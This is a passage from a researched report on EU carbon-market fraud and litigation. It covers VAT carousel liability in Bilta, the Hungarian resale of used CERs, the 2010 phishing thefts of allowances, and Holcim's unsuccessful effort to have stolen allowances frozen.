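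Tradition also argued that courts should read the words narrowly, because a criminal offence with a maximum sentence of ten years uses almost the same ones. Hodge and Briggs replied that the wording was clear and that only a dishonest outsider was at risk. They adopted the Court of Appeal's example of a manufacturer that regularly supplies fake designer clothes to a shop, knowing the shop will sell them as genuine. The manufacturer is a party to the shop's fraud even though it has no say in running the shop.

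The ruling still gives honest brokers considerable protection. An outsider is liable only if they take an active part in the fraudulent business and know of the fraud, although deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowledge. Failing to give advice is not enough, and involvement in a single fraudulent deal usually isn't either. In an earlier Bilta case, in 2015, the Supreme Court had held that section 213 also applies to people abroad, which matters for a fraud that depends on sales between countries.

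### Sixteen years to a final ruling

The liquidators filed their claim on 8 November 2017, more than eight years after the fraud. A liquidator has six years from the winding-up order to use section 213. Courts had wound up Bilta, Weston and Vehement more than six years earlier, so those claims came too late. Nathanael and Inline could still claim because courts did not order their winding up until March 2012 and June 2015. The directors had abandoned these two companies, which then disappeared from the companies register until a court restored them.

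The companies also had claims of their own against Tradition for helping their directors to betray them. The six-year limit on these claims normally ran from the events of 2009. The law allows more time if the victim could not have discovered the fraud with reasonable diligence, so Nathanael and Inline had to show that they could not have discovered it before 8 November 2011, a date on which neither company existed.

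English law treats a restored company as though it had never been dissolved. The two companies argued that they would still have had no directors or liquidators during those months, so nobody could have discovered the fraud on their behalf. Hodge and Briggs held that the law assumes only that the company continued to exist. Whether it would have had competent officers is a question of evidence, and the companies had offered none. If their argument were right, every restored company could claim extra time simply because it had been dissolved. The trial judge had found that the other three companies could have discovered the fraud in time, partly because HMRC knew about it.

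This second ruling did not change how much Tradition owed, because the sum was the same under either type of claim. Guildhall Chambers (2026), a group of English barristers, discuss the judgment together with a later High Court decision in a claim against First Curaçao International Bank. They treat both as part of a series of cases that affects how viable claims against outsiders are.

### Warning signs and the firms' defence

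The court cases and the French audit describe much the same signs, most of them visible without access to a tax file:

- New or very small companies sold huge volumes and had no trading history to explain them.
- The companies often had token capital, a mailbox for an address and a figurehead as director.
- Sellers wanted payment the same day. In the Tradition case this was unusual enough to limit the number of possible buyers and push down the price.
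- Allowances were on offer below the market price, at 98 instead of 100 in a Belgian example in Revue Banque.
- Linked companies bought and resold the same quantities at high speed, with no apparent need for the allowances.
- The paperwork was defective. Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm, bought carbon credits in 17 deals in May and June 2009 on invoices that did not name it as the customer, from a supplier with no VAT registration, as VATupdate's *Tower Bridge GP Ltd* (2022) describes.

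Most of these signs could have had innocent explanations. A factory short of cash in the recession might also have sold at a discount to be paid quickly, and a new broker might have found one very large client. But a firm could often have told the difference by asking, because a real factory could show its emissions and allocation, and a real broker could name its client.

The firms generally argued that each purchase was lawful in itself and that collecting VAT was the state's job. The courts accepted this in part, and did not hold a bank liable merely because a company further up the chain had failed to pay its tax. But a lawful purchase could still help a fraud, even through an intermediary, and a buyer that knew its purchase did so, or chose not to find out, could not rely on the tax office to stop the fraud.

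Tax authorities had a quicker remedy that did not require proof of dishonesty. They could refuse to refund the VAT if the buyer ought to have known that its purchase was connected with fraud. According to Kingsley Napley's *Does the decision in Bilta represent a more generous interpretation*, HMRC told RBS in March 2012 that it had grounds to refuse a refund, and RBS denied that it had known. Cantor Fitzgerald lost its refund in the Court of Appeal in 2022. Such a refusal moves the loss from the state to the buyer, which gives a bank a financial reason to check its suppliers before it pays them.

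## Used carbon credits sold again in 2010

In March 2010, the Hungarian government sold 793,000 carbon credits that Hungarian firms had already surrendered to cover their emissions. Within two weeks, some of them were trading as unused on BlueNext in Paris, and the exchange suspended spot trading in credits. Hungary owned the credits, and nobody had broken into an account. The resale was possible because EU and Kyoto rules differed on when a credit counted as used.

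### One credit under two sets of rules

A certified emission reduction (CER) is a credit for one tonne of emissions avoided by a project in a developing country, such as a chemical plant in India that destroys a greenhouse gas instead of releasing it. The Kyoto Protocol created CERs, and EU states could let operators use them in place of some of their allowances. The English judge Smith (2012), in *Deutsche Bank AG v Total Global Steel Ltd*, put them at about 5% of the 5.6 billion tonnes of emissions rights submitted between 2008 and 2010, or about 280 million credits.

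When an operator used a CER, the state took the CER and issued one allowance in exchange, which the operator surrendered at once. The CER then counted as used for EU purposes, but under the Kyoto Protocol, which binds states and not firms, it was still a valid unit that the state could count towards its national target.

This was reasonable because the emissions of a Hungarian cement works are also part of Hungary's national emissions, so Hungary had to cover the same tonne under Kyoto. If Hungary had been forced to cancel the CER, it would have needed another unit for that tonne. From 2005 to 2007 states did have to cancel used CERs, because they had no Kyoto targets yet and could otherwise have saved the credits to count after 2008.

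But the state did not have to retire the CER for that tonne. *Section 6 Cancellation and retirement* (2007), part of the registry regulation, required each state to retire as many Kyoto units as its operators had surrendered, but let the state choose which type. Hungary had a large surplus of assigned amount units (AAUs), the basic units of a country's Kyoto budget, because its heavy industry had shrunk since the early 1990s. It could therefore retire AAUs and keep the CERs. In March 2010 an AAU was worth €6 or €7 and an unused CER nearly €12.

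Suppose a Hungarian cement works surrenders 100,000 CERs for 100,000 tonnes of emissions. Hungary retires 100,000 AAUs for those tonnes and sells the CERs to Japan, which counts them against 100,000 tonnes of its own. The Kyoto accounting is still correct, since each unit has covered one tonne. If a German power station gets the CERs instead and surrenders them, the EU system has accepted the same 100,000 credits for 200,000 tonnes.

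Even a sale to Japan had critics. Climate Action Network's *Banking of AAU Surpluses Considered Harmful* (2010) called the swap "laundering" and warned that on a large scale it could undermine the carbon price. Hungary might never have needed its surplus AAUs, so using them to free CERs for sale allowed extra emissions elsewhere. Selling the AAUs themselves would have had the same effect, but they sold for less and came with more conditions on how to spend the money.

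### From Budapest to Paris

According to *Jelentés*, the Hungarian environment ministry's May 2010 report to parliament, Deutsche Bank's Budapest office first proposed the sale in November 2008 and supplied a supporting legal opinion. A year later it offered to sell about 1.74 million used CERs on an exchange for a 6% commission. The bank withdrew in late 2009, apparently because it feared damage to the EU market and its own reputation.

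On 18 December 2009, the central administrator added a check (number 7368) to the CITL that stopped operators from surrendering a CER twice. The Commission announced it on 26 January 2010. The check did not affect ordinary transfers, so a used CER could still pass from one account to another, and its holder might not find out it had been used until somebody tried to surrender it.

Hungary therefore looked for a buyer outside the EU system. In January a Japanese trading house agreed to pay €8.25 per credit, but the ministry dropped that deal when better offers arrived. It sold the credits to Hungarian Energy Power (HEP), a Hungarian company, for €9.10 each. Their contract stated that nobody could sell or use the credits in the EU ETS. After a trial transfer of 1,000 credits on 3 March, the ministry delivered the rest in batches between 9 and 12 March. The ministry said a Commission official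 had asked it to wait, if possible, until ministers met on 15 March.

HEP sold the credits to Microdyne UK, which sold them to Mourinio, a company based in Hong Kong. Mourinio sold them to Total Global Steel (TGS), a small commodity trading house. TGS sold 492,000 credits to Deutsche Bank's London desk and 301,000 to MF Global Energy.

The registries recorded a much shorter chain because HEP sent the credits straight to TGS's account in the UK registry. HEP told the ministry that Microdyne had reported a technical problem with its Danish account and had asked for delivery to what Microdyne described as its UK account. Registries recorded where units went but not who had bought them in between or on what conditions.

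HEP and Microdyne both said they had written the ban on EU use into their sales contracts. Mourinio did tell TGS that the CERs were "surrendered", and TGS's managing director, Martin Lonergan, mentioned this to a Deutsche Bank saleswoman by telephone on 8 March. Neither understood what the term meant. Later that day they looked up one credit's serial number on a UN website to check that it did not come from a large dam, since such credits were harder to sell. The website identified the project but did not show whether anyone had already surrendered the credit.

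Deutsche Bank paid an average of €11.66 per credit, €2.56 more than Hungary had received. The intermediaries shared the difference, which was about €1.26 million on 492,000 credits. Hungary had accepted a low price because of the ban on EU use, so most of this profit depended on a final buyer who believed the credits were ordinary.

The trade news service Point Carbon reported the Hungarian sale late on 11 March. On 16 March a BlueNext member told the ministry that it had bought 7,000 used CERs on the exchange. BlueNext could not recognise them automatically and suspended spot trading in CERs the next day. Nord Pool in Oslo and the European Climate Exchange in London also stopped trading, but found no used credits and reopened within hours.

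The ministry reports that BlueNext traced the credits to two members, which had bought them from TGS outside the exchange. One replaced them all with unused credits. The other refused, and by then its credits had reached ten more members. BlueNext reopened CER trading on 22 March, saying it had made it "impossible to trade recycled CERs" (Chestney, 2010, *EU blocks re-use of offsets BluexNext to resume*).

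Hungary's 793,000 credits were a tiny part of the market, but other governments held many more. Point Carbon counted almost 62 million used CERs in the accounts of eleven European countries, while the news site ENN reported about 100 million. Hungary cancelled its contract with HEP on 8 April and kept the roughly 950,000 credits it had not yet delivered.

An analyst quoted in *Recycled CER scandal could push carbon trading over the counter* expected traders to leave the exchanges and draw up their own documents to guarantee that credits were unused. Deutsche Bank had bought from TGS in private deals of this kind, and its paperwork proved very important.

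### Deutsche Bank v Total Global Steel

By 15 March, Deutsche Bank had learned that all 492,000 of its CERs had already been used. It demanded replacements by 19 March, received none and sued TGS in the High Court in London. It claimed €5,781,000, the value of 492,000 unused CERs at the 22 March price of €11.75.

The two firms had agreed the four deals in short telephone calls between 10 and 12 March. The bank then sent confirmation letters that set out the detailed terms and incorporated a standard industry annex on emissions trading. The annex defines an "EU Credit" as one that "may be used for determining compliance with emissions limitation commitments" under the EU scheme. Smith held that all four contracts required such credits.

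TGS argued that the bank had agreed to buy surrendered credits, because Lonergan had mentioned them on 8 March. Smith thought the bank was unlikely to spend large sums on something its saleswoman did not understand. The prices were also close to BlueNext's prices for ordinary CERs, which suggested that the bank had not agreed to buy surrendered ones.

TGS had a stronger argument about the words "may be used". The directive did not expressly forbid a second surrender, and the registry regulation did not list check 7368. TGS said its credits were therefore legally eligible, even if the log rejected them. Smith replied that this made no business sense, because a buyer has little use for a legal right to surrender a credit that the log will not accept. A Commission official had confirmed in writing that the check was working by 26 January, so TGS had broken all four contracts.

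This was enough to decide liability, but Smith also considered whether a second surrender would have been lawful. He concluded it would not, because the directive provides for exchanging one CER for one allowance, which suggests that the exchange uses up the CER. He rejected the bank's fallback argument that the central administrator could have blocked reuse even if the law had allowed it, because the check itself would then have been unlawful. The administrator of a log could use software to enforce existing rules, but not to add new ones.

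Smith did not accept that the used CERs were worthless, so the bank did not recover its full claim. They still counted under Kyoto, and some speculators might have bought them at a low enough price. He took the value of an AAU, about €6.50, as an upper limit and found that the bank had proved only that a used CER was worth no more than half that. This left a loss of €8.50 on each credit (€11.75 less €3.25), and on 11 May 2012 he assessed the damages at €4,182,000.

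TGS also complained that the bank should have moved the credits out of the EU system in time to sell them elsewhere. Smith found the bank's decision not to do so reasonable, because it had promised the Commission that it would quarantine them and had its reputation to protect. He also doubted that the bank would have found a buyer at an acceptable price. Japan had not banned used CERs, but the bank's enquiries there in late March had not led to a sale.

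### Putting a used credit beyond reuse

The Commission closed the loophole in stages. In mid-March it suspended the surrender of CERs, except for a short period from 19 April so that firms could meet the annual deadline. From the same date, the CITL blocked every transfer of a used CER except into a retirement account, which holds the units a state has counted towards its Kyoto target.

In October 2010 the Commission wrote this into law with Regulation 920/2010, published as *Chapter I Subject Matter and Definitions*. The regulation distinguished surrender, which firms use to account for their own emissions, from retirement, which states use to account for national emissions. Under its rules, a surrendered CER "may not be surrendered again" or enter the account of an operator or trader. The regulation also required a public list of the codes of all surrendered units, updated every 24 hours,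 so that buyers could check a credit before paying.

As soon as anyone counts a unit, every system that recognises it has to block its reuse. The EU counted a CER on the day of surrender, but the state might retire it months later or not at all, and in the meantime it could be traded like an unused one. Immediate cancellation would have been too strict, since the state could still legitimately count the credit once. Allowing the credit to move only to the retirement account preserved that use and prevented any other. Compute allowances would need a similar rule if more than one country's scheme accepted them.

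The new rule prevented resale but did not require states to retire their used CERs. The Hungarian ministry planned to leave the unsold ones in the state's account and hoped to carry them over past 2012. UNFCCC's *Total quantities of Kyoto Protocol units by account type*, a table for the end of 2010, lists 49.6 million AAUs and no CERs in Hungary's retirement account. The number of AAUs almost exactly matches the emissions of Hungarian installations in 2008 and 2009. Hungary had therefore used AAUs to cover even the tonnes for which its firms had surrendered CERs.

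Sartor (2011), in *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS*, judged that the resale was "not technically a case of fraud", although someone in the chain had dishonestly sold restricted credits as unrestricted ones. A Commission official had confirmed to the ministry that EU law allowed a state to sell used CERs outside the EU.

Used CERs and stolen allowances cause different problems for a buyer. A used CER was defective whoever held it, and a buyer's natural remedy was a contract claim against its own seller, as Deutsche Bank's case shows. A stolen allowance still covers a tonne of emissions, but its previous owner wants it back.

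## The phishing thefts of January 2010 and the claim against a buyer

On 28 January 2010, account holders in several national registries received e-mails that seemed to come from the registry authorities. A few recipients gave their usernames and passwords, which thieves used to move about 250,000 allowances out of German accounts. One of the robbed firms sued a company that had bought some of its allowances, and the English High Court had to decide which of the two should bear the loss.

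### False messages from the registry

Phishing means obtaining passwords through messages that imitate a trusted sender. Development and Cooperation's *Digital dangers* reports that the German e-mail appeared to come from the German Emissions Trading Authority (DEHSt), which ran the national registry. It asked recipients to enter their passwords on a website, supposedly to protect their accounts from hackers. The website was a fake that copied the Commission's visual identity, according to a Commission press release reprinted as Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading* (2010).

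Germany's Federal Environment Agency reported in *Phishing attack on emissions trading accounts* (2010) that seven of the registry's nearly 2,000 users revealed their login details. Silicon UK reported that Hans-Jürgen Nantke, the head of the agency's DEHSt unit, said thieves had stolen from six of the seven. Six accounts were enough for a large theft because one password could empty a whole account. The 250,000 stolen allowances were worth €3 million, at about €12 each. Carus (2010), in *European Commission launches investigation after 250,000 permits stolen from companies in Germany*, also reported victims in the Czech Republic.

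The Netherlands and Norway alerted the Commission, which warned the other member states. DEHSt froze transfers out of the German registry on 29 January and planned to resume normal service on 4 February. In all, 17 national registries stopped operating for a time. Trading on the Leipzig energy exchange continued, since a registry can record a sale later.

The Commission promised new security guidelines and a common plan for responding to future attacks. It also said that the attack had not compromised the central transaction log, but this did not help the victims, because the log had accepted the thieves' transfers as valid.

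### Drewsen's complaint against the registry

The paper maker Drewsen Spezialpapiere lost 88,000 allowances, more than a third of the allowances stolen in Germany, and threatened to sue DEHSt. In ICIS Heren's *DEHSt at fault, says German phishing victim* (2010), its managing director, Thomas Katzenmayer, said that DEHSt knew about the e-mails at 8:30 on 28 January but did not contact account holders until 17:00, half an hour after the thieves reached Drewsen's account. Registries in other countries had closed that morning. He also complained that the registry's security was lax compared with a bank's and that DEHSt had done nothing to help the victims recover their allowances.

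DEHSt replied that it had offered extra protection, such as letting account holders require a second person to approve each transfer, and that Drewsen had chosen not to use it. The Federal Environment Agency added that no technical measure gives complete protection if users disclose their passwords. It also said that DEHSt had warned users "immediately" on 28 January, but did not give a time.

If Katzenmayer's times are right, a prompt warning or an earlier freeze would probably have saved Drewsen's allowances. The argument about passwords is also weaker than it sounds. The British registry, unlike the German one, already required each representative to install a digital certificate on the computer used to log in, so a thief who had only the username and password could not get into the account from another machine.

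Drewsen traced its allowances almost at once to the Danish registry, and from there to a British company with only Russian contact details. But the German investigation stalled because investigators could not persuade the British authorities to take the lead. Although Drewsen had traced the allowances easily, getting them back depended on the police or courts of another country.

### From Armstrong to Winnington

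Another victim, Armstrong DLW, sued Winnington Networks in an English court instead. According to Stephen Morris's judgment in *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (Morris, 2012), Armstrong made PVC and linoleum flooring at two German factories. It had never traded allowances and kept any it did not need. Winnington, based in Crewe, England, distributed technology products and also traded allowances and other commodities.

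Winnington took no part in the phishing. Its dealings with the seller began a few days earlier, when a man calling himself Mr Singh asked whether it wanted to trade allowances with Zen Holdings, supposedly a company in Dubai. Law Gazette's *Money had and received* and a note by the law firm Clifford Chance, *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), report what happened next:

- On 25 January, Winnington asked Zen for the documents it needed to check a new client.
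- On 26 January, it received a reply from a free web-based e-mail address, without formal company details. It asked again the same day and did not get the information.
- On 28 January, an Armstrong employee answered a false registry e-mail with his account details. Within hours, the thief had sent 1,000 of Armstrong's 22,000 allowances to a Danish account and the other 21,000 to Winnington's account in the British registry.
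- The same day, Winnington agreed to buy the 21,000 allowances from Zen for €267,645, or about €12.75 each. When they arrived, it asked Zen to confirm that the sending account was Zen's.
- Zen did not answer. Winnington resold the allowances through a broker for €272,500 and paid Zen anyway, still on 28 January. The next day it was still asking for the missing documents.

Winnington made a profit of €4,855. Nobody suggested that the price should have made it suspicious, unlike the discounts common in carousel fraud.

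The sending account's number was a better clue. Every account number included codes for the country and the type of account, 120 for an operator and 121 for a trader. A Dubai trading company could open an account in Germany, but it would have had trouble explaining why it was selling from a factory operator's account. Armstrong also argued that anyone with an account number could find the holder's name on the transaction log's public website. If so, Winnington could have identified the true owner without Zen's help, even though holdings and transfers were confidential.

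### Why an allowance counts as property

Armstrong began its claim on 17 February 2010, less than three weeks after the theft. The trial took five days in October 2011, and Morris gave judgment on 11 January 2012. He first had to decide what an allowance is in English law. If it were only a personal permission from the state, like a driving licence, Armstrong could hardly claim it as stolen property.

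Morris used a three-part test from *Re Celtic Extraction*, an earlier case about waste management licences. Under this test, an exemption from a legal penalty is property if a statute entitles the holder to it, the statute allows the holder to transfer it, and it has value. An allowance meets all three conditions because an operator that surrenders enough allowances avoids a fine, EU law expressly permits their transfer, and buyers pay for allowances.

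Morris was less definite about what kind of property an allowance is. English law traditionally divides personal property into physical things and rights that the holder can enforce by suing someone. An allowance has no physical form, and its holder does not use it to sue anybody. He therefore called it intangible property and thought it mattered little whether it also counted as an enforceable right in the traditional sense.

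### Why the thief held the allowances on trust

Armstrong's successful claim was for "knowing receipt", a claim against someone who receives trust property and knows enough to make keeping it unconscionable. In a trust, one person has legal title, the formal power to deal with the property, and another has equitable title, the right to benefit from it. Courts can impose a trust on a wrongdoer who never agreed to one.

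For this claim to work, the trust had to exist before Winnington received the allowances. But they went straight from Armstrong's account to Winnington's, and the thief never held them in an account of its own. Morris treated control of the login as a kind of possession. In his view, the thief had "some form of de facto legal title" once it had the username and password, because it could then dispose of the allowances. Armstrong kept the equitable title, so the thief held the allowances on trust for Armstrong until it sent them to Winnington.

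Morris also considered what would follow if he was wrong and legal title had never left Armstrong. Armstrong could then claim the allowances or their value as their owner. Winnington could defeat that claim only if it had bought in good faith and without notice of Armstrong's rights.

### What Winnington chose not to find out

Both routes therefore depended on Winnington's state of mind. Following an earlier banking case, Morris held that a buyer is always liable if it knew the truth, shut its eyes to the obvious, or recklessly failed to ask what an honest and reasonable person would have asked. A buyer that merely knew some suspicious facts is liable only if a reasonable person would have realised from those facts that the transfer was probably improper, or would have made enquiries that revealed this.

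Winnington argued that it had wanted the documents to guard against money laundering and VAT fraud, not to check that Zen owned the allowances. This was plausible in January 2010, when carousel fraud was the best-known danger in the market. But Morris found that Winnington's staff had deliberately closed their eyes to the risk of phishing three times: when they approved the deal knowing very little about Zen, when the allowances arrived from an account that nobody had confirmed was Zen's, and when they paid without an answer to their question.

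Winnington's questions counted against it because they showed that it knew what it needed to find out. It was at fault for not waiting for the answers. It could easily have waited, since it did not have to pay until after delivery and could have kept the money until Zen replied.

Morris added that Winnington would have lost even if he had taken a milder view of its conduct, because further enquiries would have shown that the allowances probably did not belong to the seller. He held that Armstrong, which had given away its password, was entitled to a money judgment. This shifted the loss to Winnington, which had paid the thief for the allowances.

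### Criticism of the judgment

Lawyers generally found the outcome easier to accept than the reasoning. A few days after the judgment, Mitchell (2012), a law professor at University College London, wrote to a discussion group that the court's understanding of legal property rights looked "very odd". Chambers and Buckingham wrote in *Intangible Property and Proprietary Restitution in the High Court* that the case raised as many questions as it answered.

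The main dispute is over whether the thief acquired legal title to the allowances. Under a long-standing rule known as *nemo dat*, nobody can pass on a better title than they have. A car thief does not become the legal owner by getting hold of the keys, and it is not obvious why a password should be different. Clifford Chance argued that under this rule Armstrong would have kept legal title, and so would not have needed a trust to support its claim.

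But leaving the title with Armstrong creates another problem, which Clifford Chance's *Contentious Commentary* (2012) raised. Allowances exist only in a register, so one might expect the registered holder to be the legal owner, and from the moment of the transfer that was Winnington. If legal title can exist apart from the register, as Morris thought, it is also hard to explain how an honest buyer could ever get it from a thief. Buying in good faith is traditionally a defence against equitable rights, not legal ownership, apart from special cases such as negotiable instruments.

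Clifford Chance also questioned whether Morris should have considered what Winnington learned, or failed to learn, between receiving the allowances and paying for them, since suspicions that arise after a buyer has acquired something cannot make the acquisition wrongful. One answer is that the purchase was not complete until Winnington paid. If so, Zen's silence was still relevant. The objection also does not affect the finding that Winnington should not have approved the deal in the first place.

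### What German law would have protected

The allowances were in a German account when the thief took control of them, so German law would normally have decided whether title had passed. Morris did not discuss this, probably because neither side raised it.

German law relied much more on the register. Under the German emissions trading act, the *Treibhausgas-Emissionshandelsgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2004), a transfer requires an agreement between seller and buyer and an entry in the buyer's account. If the register names someone as the holder of an allowance, the law treats that entry as correct. The only exception is for a firm that knows an entry is wrong when the state issues it the allowances, for instance because it lied in its application.

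The government's explanatory memorandum, published by the German parliament, the Bundestag, says that a registered transfer is in principle irrevocable and that even a buyer in bad faith is protected, because otherwise any buyer might lose its allowances over a defect in an earlier sale. The memorandum also argues that allowances matter only for their value and are interchangeable, so money or other allowances would serve a robbed owner just as well as the stolen ones. The rule therefore left other civil claims open, especially against a buyer in bad faith, and the owner might still obtain compensation.

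It is less clear that the rule would have protected Winnington. According to the memorandum, a seller's right to sell allowances depends on whether they are in the seller's account. Zen had none of Armstrong's allowances in its own account, so Winnington could not rely on an entry in Zen's name, and Armstrong had never agreed to a transfer. The next buyer would have been much safer, because by then Winnington was the registered holder. *Phishing of European Emission Allowances and Resulting Legal Implications* (2012), an article on German law, treats the position of buyers of phished allowances as uncertain. Germany nevertheless kept the rule in its new act of July 2011, reproduced in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über den Handel mit Berechtigungen zur Emission von Treibhausgasen* (2011).

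Other countries did not agree on what an allowance was. *Legal nature of emission allowances* reports that member states variously described allowances to the Commission as financial instruments, intangible assets, property rights, state property and commodities. From 2012, an EU rule gave good-faith buyers title to the allowances they bought, but national courts still had to decide what good faith meant.

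### The robbed owner and the honest buyer

If owners could always reclaim stolen allowances, every buyer would have to worry about thefts several sales earlier that it could not check for. Buyers would then pay less for all allowances or insist on guarantees, and honest sellers would bear much of the cost.

Protecting every registered buyer avoids this but leaves the loss with the owner, whose only mistake may have been answering a convincing e-mail. That is partly reasonable, since only the owner can keep its password secret. But the rule also helps thieves, because a protected buyer has no reason to ask where the allowances came from and can pay the full price at once.

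English and German law were closer in practice than these two extremes suggest. Both protected an honest and careful buyer further down the chain, and under both the owner might have a claim against a dishonest one. They differed most over a buyer that was careless but not dishonest. The German rule generally let it keep the allowances, while under Morris's test it might have to pay for them.

The English approach gives traders a strong reason to be careful. Winnington paid €267,645 to earn €4,855, so it would have needed about 55 equally profitable deals to make up for losing the purchase price once. But the approach also slows honest trade, because a firm selling to a new buyer may have to prove its identity and its ownership of the account before it gets paid.

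## The theft from Holcim Romania in November 2010 and the power to freeze allowances

On 16 November 2010, ten months after the phishing attacks, thieves took 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian subsidiary of Holcim, a Swiss cement maker, more than six times as many as the phishers had taken from German accounts. Unlike Armstrong, which could sue a buyer because it had found out who received its allowances, Holcim did not know who held most of its stolen allowances. So it asked the Commission, whose central log recorded every transfer, to freeze them and say where they were. The Commission refused both requests, and the EU courts dismissed Holcim's claim for damages.

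### Ten unauthorised transfers

Holcim notified the Romanian authorities of ten unauthorised transfers from two of its accounts, according to AFP's *Romania probes carbon credits theft from Swiss Holcim* (2011). At that day's price of €14.60, the allowances were worth about €23 million. Holcim's two Romanian plants emitted about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2009, according to *BlueNext Waits for Romania to Confirm Theft of CO2* (Airlie and Krukowska, 2010). The thieves therefore took enough allowances to cover roughly a year and a half of the plants' emissions.

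The thieves used a stolen username and password. A Commission spokeswoman, quoted by Business Review, said there were reports of a computer virus called Nimkey, which mostly targeted American banks but could also capture registry users' login details. Such a virus can steal a password without the user answering a phishing e-mail. The Romanian registry said the breach lay with the account holder, according to ICIS Heren's *Organised crime agency investigating EUA theft* (2010). A Nimkey infection on a Holcim computer would fit that explanation, but nobody has publicly shown that there was one. Global Cement's *Grand Theft Carbon* (2014) described the thieves' method as still unclear.

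Sources also disagree about where the allowances went first. HotNews.ro's *CO2 certificates worth 15 million euro, stollen from Holcim Romania* reported Holcim's announcement on 30 November that one million had gone to Liechtenstein and 600,000 to a company with accounts in Italy and the United Kingdom. The CJEU instead says that one million went to Italy and 600,000 to Liechtenstein. The court's version is more likely because it had the later and fuller record. But Holcim was still giving its original figures in mid-December, after it had recovered about 600,000 allowances and presumably knew where they had been.

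Within hours, the stolen allowances passed through accounts in the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic. They were eventually sold on BlueNext and on Climex, an Amsterdam exchange. *Holcim mulls next move after EU court rejects carbon theft lawsuit* (Szabo, 2014) traces this route and reports that European authorities later returned about 695,000 allowances to Holcim, leaving about 905,000 missing. International Power and ScottishPower, among others, surrendered some of the missing allowances to cover their own emissions, and said they had bought them in good faith.

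### Eight months of letters

The CJEU's judgment sets out what Holcim and others asked for and what the Commission replied:

- **24 November 2010:** Holcim notified the Commission and asked it to have the national registries freeze the allowances and block the accounts they had passed through. The next day it filed a complaint with the Romanian public prosecutor.
- **2 December:** Holcim's lawyers asked the Commission to suspend access to those accounts.
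- **14 December:** A Commission head of unit replied that recovering the allowances was a matter for national law and national police. The Commission had no power to block them, he or she wrote, and information about transfers was confidential for five years. Holcim had also asked for a halt to all transfers until the registries had the security measures usual in banking. The official called this disproportionate and without legal basis.
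- **22 December:** The Commission's director-general for climate, who was also the log's central administrator, gave a similar answer.
- **28 December:** Another company asked a Brussels court to make the Commission name the holders of allegedly stolen allowances and block the registries where they were. Holcim applied to join this case in February.
- **11 January 2011:** Romanian prosecutors sent the Belgian authorities a formal request for judicial assistance. They wanted the Commission to supply data on the stolen allowances and stop further transfers of them.
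- **7 April:** The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF), which is part of the Commission, sent the prosecutors a CD-ROM and a hard drive with 300 gigabytes of information. On the same day the Commission again refused to give Holcim the data.
- **31 May:** Holcim's lawyer asked the Commission to prevent anyone from surrendering the allowances and to return them to their owner, or at least to block them.
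- **3 June:** The Brussels court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. CemNet, a cement industry news site, reported instead that the court had found the data confidential, but the CJEU's account is more reliable.
- **18 July:** The Commission repeated that it could not block the allowances because they were still legally valid for compliance.

The last reply came after the 30 April surrender deadline and the 30 June cancellation date, so any of Holcim's allowances that another firm had surrendered by the deadline no longer existed.

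### Buyers who found stolen allowances

Holcim published the serial numbers of the missing allowances on its website. An analyst quoted in *EU CO2 Permits Stolen From Romania's Holcim Account* (Airlie, 2010) pointed out that the registries were a closed electronic system and could track the allowances. But Holcim could not tell from the serial numbers alone who now held them, so it had to rely on holders to check their accounts against the list and come forward.

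CarbonDesk, the London broker that had supplied Royal Bank of Scotland, came forward in January 2011, saying that it had received some of Holcim's allowances and that the British registry had refused to help. Its chief executive, Brett Stacey, complained that it would be "so easy to put a block on tainted credits". The Environment Agency, which ran the registry, referred questions to the EU, as Airlie (2011) reported in *CarbonDesk Says Failed to Get U.K. Help on Stolen Carbon Permits*. Yet the Commission's director-general for climate, Jos Delbeke, had already said publicly on 3 December 2010 that recovery was a matter for national authorities.

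Airlie and Krukowska reported that BlueNext had asked the Romanian registry to confirm the theft and wanted Romania to clarify who owned any allowances that had since changed hands. Until Romania responded, BlueNext treated trades as final under French law if the holder had acquired the allowances lawfully.

Some market operators made their own lists, including the exchange GreenX, which compiled one from public sources and refused delivery of the listed allowances. GreenX's *Advisory Notice Attachment Affected List of EUAs* did not guarantee that the list was complete or accurate. Sources described one block both as allowances and as CERs, so GreenX also excluded 92,000 CERs as a precaution. Such a list kept stolen allowances off one exchange, but a holder could still sell them elsewhere or surrender them.

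In April 2011 the law firm HFW, which thought the odds favoured the thieves, advised robbed companies to alert the exchanges immediately and publish the serial numbers of the stolen allowances, because the EU had no hotline for reporting a theft and no public way to track them.

### Why the Commission could not freeze particular allowances

The Commission had the technical means to block individual units and had been blocking used CERs since April 2010. But it believed it had no legal power to block stolen allowances, and the courts later agreed.

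Holcim's case turned on three rules that could block transfers:

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2003/87/EC, Article 20 | The log's automated check finds an irregularity | National registries must not register the transaction, or later ones in the same allowances, until someone resolves the problem |
| 2004 registry regulation, Article 27 | An installation's verified emissions are missing on 1 April | The national administrator blocks transfers out of that operator's account |
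| 2004 registry regulation, Article 69 | A security breach threatens the integrity of a registry or the whole system | The administrator may suspend all access to the registry or the log |

Article 20 came closest to what Holcim needed, because it could stop particular allowances wherever they went. But the process began only when an automated check produced an error code, and a transfer ordered with a stolen password passed every check. A letter from the victim could not start the process. Holcim complained that the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that heard its case, had expected it to prove that an automated check could have detected the theft.

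Article 69 had the opposite problem, since it could be used in response to a theft, but only to close a whole registry or the log. National administrators readily used this kind of power. ICIS Heren reported that several abruptly closed their registries over a weekend in mid-December 2010, after police warned of an attack. The Commission suspended transfers across the whole system in January 2011, after further thefts.

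National administrators could also suspend a suspect's password, which might have stopped a thief who still held the allowances. Suspension was little help once the allowances had reached an exchange's customers, whom nobody suspected.

In the used-credits case, the English judge thought the log could enforce only existing rules. That view supports the Commission here, because no rule made a stolen allowance invalid for compliance.

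Owen Lomas, a lawyer quoted by Airlie and Krukowska, said the drafters of the trading rules had not anticipated theft. This probably explains the gap.

### Who could see the transfers

Article 10 of the 2004 regulation, as amended in October 2010, listed law enforcement and tax authorities, OLAF, Europol and the national registry administrators as bodies that could obtain confidential registry data. The list did not include the owners of stolen allowances. The listed bodies could request transaction data if they needed it to investigate fraud, money laundering or other serious crime.

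Holcim sued the Commission in the General Court on 11 July 2012. It demanded €14.60 for each of its 905,000 missing allowances, or about €13.2 million, plus interest at 8% a year. The whole claim came to about €17.6 million. Holcim argued at the hearing that companies in the trading system should be able to expect security (Henning, 2014, *Holcim Romania seeks EU compensation for carbon-permit theft*).

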